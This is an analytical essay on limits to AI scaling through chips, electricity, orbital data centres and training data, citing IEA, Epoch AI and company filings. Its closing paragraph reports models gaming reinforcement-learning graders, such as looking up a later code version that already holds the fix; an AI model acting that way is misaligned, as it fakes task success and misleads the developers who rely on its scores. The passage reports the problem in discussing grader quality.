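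Estimates of Huawei's gap with Nvidia vary widely, but all put Huawei far behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of compute at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. A longer Epoch AI study estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives a gap of about 100-fold. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping export controls and says that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. The estimates probably differ in which years they compare and whether they count stockpiled parts.

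In another sign of a chip shortage, Huawei has shelved sales of AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Trade policy could ease the shortage much faster than new factories. According to the CFR article's calculations, exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

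### Could AI shorten the chain?

A runaway scenario needs AI to speed up its own supply of chips. It could do this by improving chip design, by getting more good chips out of existing factories, or by helping to build new factories faster. (Improving the software that runs on existing chips is a separate route, which needs no new hardware.)

Design probably has the most room for improvement. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times faster than the previous generation, Hopper, although both use essentially the same manufacturing process. Most of the gain came from chip design, networking and software. This weakens his argument against older factories, since some of those improvements would work on 7nm chips too. It also suggests that an AI good at chip design could add a lot of compute without any new lithography machines. Google has used AI to lay out parts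 of its TPUs for several generations, though researchers dispute how much better the layouts are than human engineers' layouts.

Getting more from existing factories would also help quickly, because a gain applies to every machine already installed. If AI made EUV machines 10 percent faster, the gain across the 340 in use at the start of 2027 would be equivalent to adding 34 machines, which is 40 percent of the number ASML plans to build that year. ASML (2025) partnered with the French AI company Mistral, partly to make its machines more productive and to raise its customers' yield (the share of chips that work). ASML has not yet reported a gain from the partnership.

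There is even less evidence that AI can speed up factory construction, where much of the time goes into putting up buildings and waiting for machinery. Yet faster construction could make a large difference. Suppose the chip industry reinvested everything it earned and each investment paid for itself after a year of operation. With a three-year wait for new capacity, the delay formula used for solar panels gives a doubling time of about two years. Halving the payback time would reduce the doubling time to 17 months. Cutting the wait to one year instead would reduce it to 15 months.

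## How quickly can electricity be supplied to AI data centres?

Chips can be running in a data centre within months of leaving the factory, but the power stations and grid connections they depend on often take years to build. Forecasts of AI's power needs are easy to misread because some describe one training run, others one site, and others all the world's data centres, which differ in power use by factors of ten or more.

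### A run, a site and a sector

Among training runs with known hardware, those for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used the most power. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, xAI used at least 100,000 H100 chips in a data centre with a peak draw of about 150 megawatts (MW). OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 22 MW. The power used by the largest runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year and would reach roughly 400 to 600 MW by late 2026 if that trend continued, though few developers publish enough data to check.

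A site can be larger than any training run inside it, because it may also hold chips for experiments and serving users. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic–Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW for its computers alone. Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW, about the average power use of the city of San Diego. Cooling and other equipment add 10 to 30 percent. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

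The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW). This total includes web hosting, company databases and everything else that runs on servers. According to Enlit World, the IEA expects AI-focused centres to triple their use to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies they used about 155 TWh in 2025, or 18 GW on average.

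### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

EPRI and Epoch forecast the power of the largest training run in 2030. They started with the growth of training compute and divided it by two trends that reduce the power needed. Chips do more calculation with each unit of energy every year, and developers train for longer, which spreads the work over more days and so needs fewer chips at once:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration).

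EPRI and Epoch assumed that each year compute would grow 4.2-fold, efficiency by 33 to 52 percent and duration by 10 to 20 percent. With middle values for the last two, power grows by 4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. Their simulation gave 2.2- to 2.9-fold. Power starts at about 100 MW in early 2025, and the small difference in growth rates compounds into a wide range of forecasts, from 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and from 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

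The length of training runs is the most debatable input. Runs had been getting 26 to 50 percent longer each year and had reached about 100 days. They cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a run of more than 14 or 15 months would lose to one that started later with better chips and methods and finished at the same time. EPRI and Epoch assumed that developers would respond to this limit by building bigger clusters. If developers accepted slower growth in compute instead, the forecast would fall. The bottom of the range does not depend on this assumption, since 2.2-fold growth continues the historical trend.

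EPRI and Epoch estimated demand for power but did not model whether anyone could supply it. They said it was unclear whether a 10 GW training run would be feasible by 2030.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single location could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. Aluminium smelters, which are among the largest industrial users of electricity, use about 1 GW each. At the time, the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia shared 5 GW, and the newest American power stations above 3 GW had taken around five years to build. New Carlisle has reached 1 GW, the low end of Epoch's estimate, four years early. If the power capacity of the largest data centre keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 GW in late 2028.

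Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google did when it trained Gemini models in more than one metropolitan area. Epoch estimated that a distributed run could draw 2 to 45 GW. In its central case, American data-centre capacity grows by 15 percent a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and devote 80 percent of its share to one run, which gives 8 GW.

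Because AI gets whatever power is left over, small changes in the total greatly change the estimate. The same method gives about 3 GW for the run at 10 percent growth and about 16 GW at 20 percent. It also assumes that other uses are supplied first, which seems unlikely if AI companies will pay more.

### The IEA's outlook for 2030

In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, an average of 114 GW (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Their electricity use would grow by about 16 percent a year from 2025, doubling in nearly five years. Kauf's IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), identifies bottlenecks in grid connections, transmission lines, transformers, gas turbines, memory and advanced chip packaging.

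AI's total compute has been growing far faster, about 2.3-fold a year. Better chips explain part of the difference. Epoch AI found that the record compute of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every ten months for power, so compute per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the power that AI chips need grows by about 64 percent a year (2.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.64).

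Most data-centre electricity still goes to uses other than AI, and consumption for those uses is growing slowly. AI-focused centres used about a quarter of the electricity in 2024. In 2025 their consumption rose by 50 percent and other centres' consumption rose by about 6 percent, so the total rose by 17 percent.

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making a video or running an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query, so total consumption keeps rising.

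Efficiency and AI's small share account for most of the gap in 2025, but they cannot do so through 2030. As AI's share rises, total consumption should grow faster, unless AI's own growth slows. Tripling in five years means growth of only 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. The table shows what different rates would imply, starting from 18 GW and assuming efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year.

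| Growth in AI-focused centres' electricity use | Average power in 2030 (GW) | Growth in compute | Doubling time of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year (IEA outlook) | 53 | 1.75-fold a year | 15 months |
| 50% a year (the rate in 2025) | 134 | 2.1-fold a year | 11 months |
| 64% a year (recent compute trend) | 210 | 2.3-fold a year | 10 months |

(EPRI also used 64 percent but reached only 120 GW of capacity, because it started from 10 GW and counted AI chips more narrowly.)

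The IEA's path would be a clear slowdown, but it would still let compute double every 15 months. Because efficiency is rising, a limit on electricity restricts compute much less than it appears to.

The outlook is hard to reconcile with chip production. In it, average AI demand grows by about 35 GW in five years, which requires about 50 GW of capacity if the sites run at 70 percent of their peak. On the rough estimates given earlier for chip output, the chips made in 2026 need 20 GW and those made in 2027 will need 39 GW. Without power freed by retiring old chips, these two years of production would use up the five-year increase before the end of 2027. Either chip sales will slow sharply, many chips will have no power, or the outlook is too low.

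The IEA's outlook is probably too low. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected 75 percent more in 2026, or about $700 billion. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the spending behind the outlook at $4 trillion. If that covers 2026 to 2030, it is slightly more than five years of spending at the 2026 level, so the IEA seems to expect investment to level off almost immediately. Morales also mentions 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, enough to account for all the AI growth in the outlook.

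### How long each source of power takes

Long lead times for equipment are a particular problem when demand grows this fast. If AI's power use grows by 64 percent a year, it will be 2.7 times as large after a two-year wait and 12 times as large after a five-year wait. Buyers facing the longer wait must commit to a very bold forecast, and manufacturers must build factories based on it.

The quickest source is often the existing grid. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, and estimates that better grid technology and flexible connections could allow up to 1,600 GW of them to connect in the near term. Much of this is wind, solar and storage, so data centres would not get the full 1,600 GW. With a flexible connection, a data centre gets power sooner but agrees to cut its use, or switch to its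 own supply, when the grid is short of power.

The grid has plenty of spare capacity that data centres could use. American power stations could produce about 1,200 GW in 2023 but averaged 477 GW, because grids must be able to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days. Part of the difference is wind and solar capacity that operators can't turn on at will, but a good deal of it is idle conventional plant. Data centres also tend to reserve larger connections than they use at first. A training run can pause for a few hours more easily than a service with millions of users can. Once data centres have used this spare capacity, further growth needs new power stations.

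Solar farms are quick to build, usually within a year or two of getting permits. Suppose a site needs a constant 1 GW and its panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average. It then needs 4 GW of panels, covering roughly 80 to 100 square kilometres, and about 16 GWh of batteries to get through a night. To get through several cloudy days, it also needs more panels or a backup generator. Most technology companies instead buy solar power under contract and stay connected to the grid. Meta, for example, bought the output of a 350 MW solar farm in Missouri and a 300 MW one in Arizona. These contracts add to the energy supplied over a year, but they don't guarantee power at night.

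Many American developers have turned to on-site gas generators to avoid waiting for a grid connection. xAI used them in Memphis while it waited for a larger connection, and its first Colossus site grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100s in under six months. Kauf counts 47 GW of such gas projects in the United States, but according to the IEA, only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. currentclimatedp's newsletter summary of the IEA's findings, *The IEA Weighs in*, gives 70 GW for on-site projects of all kinds, with 5.6 GW under construction.

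A site without grid backup needs spare generators, and the IEA estimates that developers must build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre demands. The site also needs batteries, because thousands of chips start and stop work at the same time. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* describes a block of AI servers whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, much faster than a gas turbine can respond. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity to power data centres by 2030. Allowing for spare capacity, that would meet about 9 to 21 GW of demand.

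On-site gas generation often needs the same turbines that utilities want. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and their lead time is five years, compared with two to three years for transformers, according to currentclimatedp. A turbine ordered today would arrive in late 2031, so most of the large turbines that will run in 2030 are already on order. This matters most in the United States, where natural gas is likely to supply around 60 percent of data centres' electricity by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). In China, coal is likely to supply nearly half of the energy for AI data centres.

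New reactors will take longest. Technology companies have signed conditional deals for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the capacity covered by these deals rose from 25 to 45 GW. The deals help developers raise money, but few of the reactors are likely to run before the 2030s. Buying power from an existing reactor is quicker, but it adds nothing to total supply, and other customers may object. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, and two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 MW, arguing that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs.

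### Can money buy a way round?

Power is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion when it reaches 1.53 GW, or $38 billion per gigawatt. If a gas plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt, roughly the recent American price, a gigawatt of generation costs $2.5 billion. Building 70 percent extra capacity raises that to $4.3 billion, about a ninth of the cost of the site per gigawatt. An owner who writes the site off over five years loses more than $600 million per gigawatt for each idle month. Paying twice as much for the gas plant would therefore be worthwhile if it got the site running seven months sooner.

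Epoch's 2024 estimate was less favourable, putting the cost of power infrastructure at around 40 percent of the cost of the chips by 2030. Epoch found that power would run short before chips, but this finding covered only the supply that others were already planning to build. Despite the cost, Epoch thought that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity by planning three to five years ahead.

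Construction since then mostly supports the view that companies can get around the problem by spending more. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of AI factories more than tripled in 18 months. OpenAI planned 1.2 GW at Abilene by 2026, and in November the site had about 1 GW, assuming cooling adds a fifth to the power its computers use. The project is a little behind schedule, but the grid doesn't appear to have stopped it.

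The case for power as the binding constraint is stronger for the sector as a whole. Spending has soared since the IEA's 2025 report, but the agency has barely changed its central projection for 2030 because it expects bottlenecks to absorb much of the extra money. According to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*, the IEA warned in that report that grid strain could delay up to a fifth of data-centre projects. The IEA also notes that several jurisdictions have temporarily banned new data centres while grid operators work through their backlogs.

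A 10 GW training run would use less than 1 percent of American generating capacity, and a rich developer could outbid others for the turbines and grid connections. But if every developer bids, the price rises and the number of turbines stays the same until manufacturers expand. Electricity supply is therefore unlikely to prevent the largest single training run of 2030 if its developer orders early, but it could well slow the growth of AI's total compute.

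Chip supply, rather than electricity, now seems to be the main limit on AI data centres in the United States, as Patel argues. Memory prices have jumped and TSMC has no spare capacity. If power were scarcer than chips, companies would have chips they could not use and would stop competing for more. Power could become the main limit again soon, because if current growth continues, the chips made in 2028 would need about 76 GW, more than all the world's data centres used on average in 2025.

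## Would data centres in orbit escape the limits on Earth?

A data centre in orbit needs no land, grid connection or gas turbine, and in the right orbit it is always in sunlight. Several companies now want to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites to avoid the long wait for power on Earth, but they would have to launch every panel, radiator and chip on a rocket.

### The proposals

SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio links in the United States, to approve a million data-centre satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company also asked to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines. The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, in November, but set deadlines. According to Riley's *FCC clears SpaceX to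 put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or it loses the licence.

SpaceX's own targets are far more ambitious. Its stock-market prospectus, the *S-1/A*, describes launching 100 gigawatts (GW) of computing a year, with the first satellites in 2028 at the earliest. By September its finance chief was saying 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports a target of 1 GW by the end of 2027, growing tenfold each year after that. The first model, AI1, is 70 metres across, has 150 kilowatts (kW) of solar panels and supplies its computers with 120 kW on average, according to Quartz (2026). Each satellite would carry a version of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin rack.

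Google's Project Suncatcher is at an earlier stage. The Next Web reports that Google and the satellite company Planet Labs plan to launch two test satellites carrying Google's TPU chips by early 2027. Later versions would fly in clusters of 81, with each cluster about a kilometre across. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites. The hardware in orbit so far is tiny by comparison. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip.

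### One gigawatt in orbit

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that convert 25 percent of it produce 340 watts per square metre, so generating a gigawatt takes about 3 square kilometres of panels. A solar farm on the ground needs 80 to 100 square kilometres for the same steady output.

That comparison assumes an orbit that follows the line between day and night. Under the layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), about half the satellites would instead fly at 30 degrees to the equator. They would spend roughly a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow, so they would need batteries and about 50% more panels to run continuously.

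Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which a satellite can lose only by radiating it. Each face of a radiator sheds

ε × σ × T⁴ watts per square metre,

where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating. At 300 K, two faces together shed 827 watts, so a gigawatt needs 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth adds to this. Running the radiator at 350 K would nearly halve the area.

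An orbital data centre's radiators would be smaller than its solar panels, although critics often present cooling as the fatal flaw. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called the argument over radiators "bizarre" because the company already has 10,000 satellites in orbit. He is right that the physics is familiar, but the first Starlink internet satellites had only about 10 kW of solar power each.

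*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes removing the separate radiator by mounting chips on the back of the solar panels. The idea is sound because a black plate facing the Sun settles at about 331 K, or 58°C, whether the sunlight becomes heat at once or passes through a chip first. However, spreading the chips over a large area makes it harder to move data between them quickly.

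In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates the panel and radiator area a data centre in orbit would need, allowing for ageing panels, heat from the surroundings and the power a satellite uses to run itself. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the base case needs 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels and 2.5 square kilometres of radiator.

Mass matters more than area. If each satellite supplies 100 watts of computing per kilogram of its total mass, a gigawatt of computing requires 10,000 tons of satellites. Launching them would take 100 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, at its planned 100 tons per flight. SpaceX's prospectus assumes slightly more than 100 watts per kilogram. For AI1 itself, Billionaires.Africa (2026) gives 70 watts per kilogram. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) lists the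 first Starlink satellites, which carried no AI chips, at 300 kilograms and 10 kW, or 33 watts per kilogram.

| Basis | Watts per kg | Tons per GW | Launches of 100 tons | Launch cost at $200 per kg | Launch cost at $3,400 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's goal | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | $2 billion | $34 billion |
| AI1 as announced | 70 | 14,300 | 143 | $2.9 billion | $49 billion |
| First Starlink satellites | 33 | 30,000 | 300 | $6 billion | $102 billion |
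| Turyshev, light case | 29 | 34,000 | 340 | $6.8 billion | $116 billion |
| Turyshev, heavy case | 17 | 59,000 | 590 | $12 billion | $201 billion |

(The higher price is roughly what a dedicated launch on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 costs per kilogram. The lower one is a common forecast for Starship.)

The AI1 figure looks optimistic. At 70 watts per kilogram, a 120 kW satellite weighs 1.7 tons, while an ordinary Nvidia rack of that power weighs about 1.4 tons. At the best values in Turyshev's survey of space hardware, the solar panels would weigh 0.9 tons and the radiators about 0.3, leaving roughly half a ton for the computers, batteries, thrusters and everything else. SpaceX would have to use lighter panels than any in the survey or remove most of the rack's weight, and perhaps both. SpaceX has since raised AI1's average power to about 160 kW, according to the accessory seller Basenor's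 *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), which would make the target harder to meet unless the satellite also gets heavier.

### What launches would have to cost

Chips cost about the same in orbit as on Earth, so orbital data centres save money only if building and launching the satellites costs less than the buildings, power and cooling they replace. Turyshev puts that infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt on Earth. To compete, a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. The $40,000 estimate is too high if it excludes chips, because the Colossus 2 data centre will cost about $38,000 per kilowatt with its chips included.

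At SpaceX's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the lower benchmark allows $1,000 per kilogram for building and launching a satellite. Launch on a Falcon 9 alone costs more than three times that. If Starship brings the launch cost down to $200 per kilogram, $800 remains for building each kilogram of satellite. That would be very cheap for a spacecraft, but mass production might achieve it, since cars sell for about $20 per kilogram.

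Google expects launch prices to fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, when orbit would start to compete with the cost of energy on Earth. That threshold makes sense for light satellites. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite that weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt costs 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour over five years, less than most American factories pay for electricity. At Turyshev's figure of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

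SpaceX's best argument is that data centres in orbit could start running sooner than those on Earth. A gigawatt of idle chips costs its owner more than $600 million a month, so a $2 billion launch bill is worth paying if the satellites start running four months earlier than a site on Earth could. But chips also lose value while they wait for a satellite or a rocket.

### Ten thousand launches a year

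By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had put a total of about 7,400 tons into orbit, which is not enough for one gigawatt of satellites even at its target weight. Its busiest year up to then was 2025, when Falcon 9 flew about 165 times. If every flight had carried a full load, the total for the year would have been just under 3,000 tons, or 0.3 gigawatts of satellites at 100 watts per kilogram.

Launching 100 GW a year would mean lifting a million tons on 10,000 Starship flights, or 27 a day. Later versions of Starship might carry twice as much, which would halve the number of flights. SpaceX told the FCC that Starship could launch "millions of tons" a year once it was flying at full rate. When SpaceX filed its prospectus, Starship had made 12 test flights and had not begun delivering payloads.

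A million tons is about 350 times the 2025 total, or a little over eight doublings. SpaceX's launches roughly doubled every two years between 2020 and 2025, and at that pace it would reach 100 GW a year in the early 2040s. If tonnage doubled every year, it would get there in about 2034. Under the target of tenfold annual growth, it would get there in 2029, which seems very unlikely for a rocket that was still in testing in mid-2026. Amazon, which has a rival satellite business, told the FCC that Starmind was "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". SpaceX replied that it was inconsistent for Amazon to call the plan both unrealistic and a threat to competition.

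Rocket fuel would not limit data centres in orbit. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tons of methane per flight, or 500 megajoules for each kilogram it delivers. A satellite that supplies 100 watts per kilogram generates that much energy in about two months. Ten thousand flights would use less than half a percent of the world's natural gas.

Limits on the size of the constellation could be more serious. SpaceX's licence allows a million satellites, which would supply only 120 GW if they were like AI1. At 100 GW a year, SpaceX would reach that limit in just over a year unless it built larger satellites. It also can't use orbits above 600 km, which include four of its six groups, until the FCC accepts a final debris plan. SpaceX points out that the satellites would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km, but collisions are still a concern because every satellite crosses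 the paths of many others thousands of times a year.

Old satellites are another problem. If each one burned up in the atmosphere after five years, launching a million tons a year would eventually mean burning a million tons a year, compared with the roughly 15,000 tons that meteoroids bring in. Nobody knows what that much vaporised metal would do to the ozone layer, and SpaceX says it will expand in phases to measure the effects. It asked to send some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits instead, but the FCC deferred a decision because it had too little information.

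### Radiation, repairs and data links

Radiation looks manageable for missions of a few years. According to OODA Loop, Google exposed its TPUs to a proton beam at a dose equivalent to five years in orbit, and none failed permanently. Radiation can also flip bits without damaging a chip. This matters more for a long training run than for a chatbot's reply, because an undetected error can spread through the rest of the run.

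Repair is harder in orbit. SpaceX plans to test chips thoroughly before launch and move work to other satellites when some fail. If 5 percent of a satellite's chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, it loses about 12 percent of its potential computing over five years. If chips and servers make up three quarters of the cost of a site like Colossus 2, that loss is worth over $3 billion per gigawatt, more than the cost of launch at $200 per kilogram. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers replaceable 5 kW cartridges, with spares taking half a year to arrive, but this requires docking equipment and many more flights.

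Five years is also about as long as AI chips stay competitive. On Earth, the owner can put new chips in the same building and keep using the same power station for decades. In orbit, the panels and radiators are usually lost with the chips, so the owner has to pay to launch everything again.

The link between an orbiting data centre and the ground should be fast enough for chatbots. Turyshev calculates that a 10-gigabit-per-second link to a one-megawatt satellite running at half capacity carries about 9 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing. If a text query uses 0.3 watt-hours and transfers 10 kilobytes, chatbots need only about 0.03 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour.

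Training a large model is much harder, because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly. Google proposes to fly satellites close together and connect them with lasers. But even at 120 kilowatts each, a cluster of 81 would have less than 10 megawatts, while xAI used a data centre of about 150 megawatts to train Grok 4. SpaceX's prospectus accordingly emphasises inference, which means running finished models. A model that fits on AI1's 72 chips would need no fast link between satellites.

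### Orbit does not make more chips

Satellites need as many chips as data centres on the ground do. SpaceX's plan for 100 GW a year would need about five times the world's estimated output of AI chips in 2026, and about half of what all the world's EUV lithography machines could support in 2030. Musk acknowledged the problem when he said of a planned chip factory, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," as quoted in SpaceNews' *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*.

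Terafab, SpaceX's joint project with Tesla and Intel, aims in the long term to produce one terawatt of chips a year. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, that would take about 3,500 machines, while ASML may be able to make 110 in 2028. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the partners have not yet settled timelines or spending for any specific project.

Moving chips to orbit adds to the world's computing only if power becomes scarcer than chips. Even if SpaceX met its target of tenfold growth, it would have roughly 10 GW in orbit by the end of 2028, while the chips made that year could need 76 GW. Orbital data centres are therefore likely to be a small addition to those on the ground for the rest of this decade.

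### Building satellites on the Moon

SpaceX's plans beyond 100 GW depend on the Moon. Its prospectus says that a lunar presence would allow AI computing to grow by terawatts a year and describes a "lunar mass driver" like the one O'Neill proposed. At 100 watts per kilogram, a terawatt of satellites weighs 10 million tons. Launching that from Earth every year would take 274 Starship flights a day.

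Lunar factories could make the panels, radiators and frames from local soil. If computers make up a quarter of each satellite's mass and still come from Earth, the Moon could supply the other 7.5 million tons a year. By O'Neill's figures, launching this would take mass drivers weighing 45,000 to 150,000 tons in total. The 2.5 million tons of computers would still need 25,000 Starship flights a year, so lunar manufacturing would cut launches from Earth only fourfold until lunar factories could make chips too.

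The factories would also take time to grow. If they produced their own mass every year, as NASA's 1980 design assumed, SpaceX would need 7.5 million tons of them. A 100-ton factory that doubled yearly would take 16 years to reach that size, and its owners would have to use all its output for growth until then.

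## Will AI training run short of data or time?

Training an AI model requires data as well as chips and electricity, so the account should include all three. Language models learn from text split into tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word, and people have written a limited amount of text. Unlike fuel, text can be reused, and developers can also have a model write more or replace some of the text with practice on problems that software can mark.

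### How much data a training run needs

A training run takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and D is the number of tokens. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the formula gives C = 0.3 × D².

In 2024 the largest known datasets held about 15 trillion tokens. That much text suits a model with 750 billion parameters, which would take 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train. With 30 times as much text, roughly the whole indexed web, a developer could train a model with 30 times as many parameters, using 900 times the compute. So when compute quadruples in a year, data only has to double. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations projected for 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens.

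The stock of text grows far more slowly than that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 percent a year.

### Forecasts that text would run out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The projected date then moved later because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages trained models better than hand-picked collections did, and that models could be trained on the same text several times with little harm.

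*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten by 2024) estimated that the indexed web held 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Filtering would leave 10 to 40 percent of that, but training on the remainder repeatedly would multiply its effective size by up to five, giving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. If past trends continued, a single training run would use all of it in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Hiring writers would not help much, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

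Epoch AI's 2024 study added pictures and video and estimated 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations. Much of the uncertainty comes from how many text tokens each picture should count as. Epoch's central guess was 22, but the encoding schemes it looked at ranged from 2 to 290. Its example for the top of the range also counts ten passes over the data as ten times as much data, which is generous.

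### What developers did instead

The first deadline has arrived, and training runs are still growing. Developers bought some text, for example through OpenAI's licensing deals with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media. They also trained on more images. The biggest change was greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a grader (usually a program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. OpenAI's o1 model made this standard for mathematics and coding, and developers have since extended it to agents that use software.

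Training a model through practice takes very little human writing. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model's reasoning on tens of millions of human-written tokens, from which the model generated trillions of its own. That is very roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human-written one. Epoch concluded in 2025 that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole would not.

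### Rereading and rewriting

Experiments on repeated text have also improved the outlook. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) restates the usual rule that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fade quickly. Kim and colleagues tested how far unlimited compute could stretch 200 million tokens. With standard methods, more passes or more parameters eventually made the model worse, because it memorised its training text. They fixed this by penalising large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. Standard training would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match the result. On mathematical text, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion.

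Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches help too. A batch is the set of tokens a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Smaller batches raised the useful number of passes through the data from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 40 to 112 for a model a tenth of that size. Other changes, including reshuffling the documents before each pass, raised these numbers to 32 and 240. But small batches make training slow. Min tried several ways to get the same benefit with large batches, including adding artificial noise, and none worked clearly or consistently.

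Text written by models has a more mixed record. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model, training on large datasets reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than with ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster, and training only on model-written textbooks gave notably worse results on many subjects. Larger models did not necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion parameters. Synthetic text therefore seems to make the supply of human text last longer, but not to replace it.

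Generating synthetic training text also takes compute. Epoch speculatively estimated in 2024 that generating good enough text for a larger model would take about as much compute as training on it. That would double the compute needed for a run, which would delay it by only six months if available compute quadruples every year.

### What is scarce now

The scarce input for reinforcement learning is tasks with graders that a model cannot fool. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for Epoch's newsletter, found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on tasks and the simulated software they run in. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, so the main difficulty is quality rather than money. Models find ways to score well without doing the work,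 such as looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix, and a grader needs many rounds of repair before it stops rewarding this.

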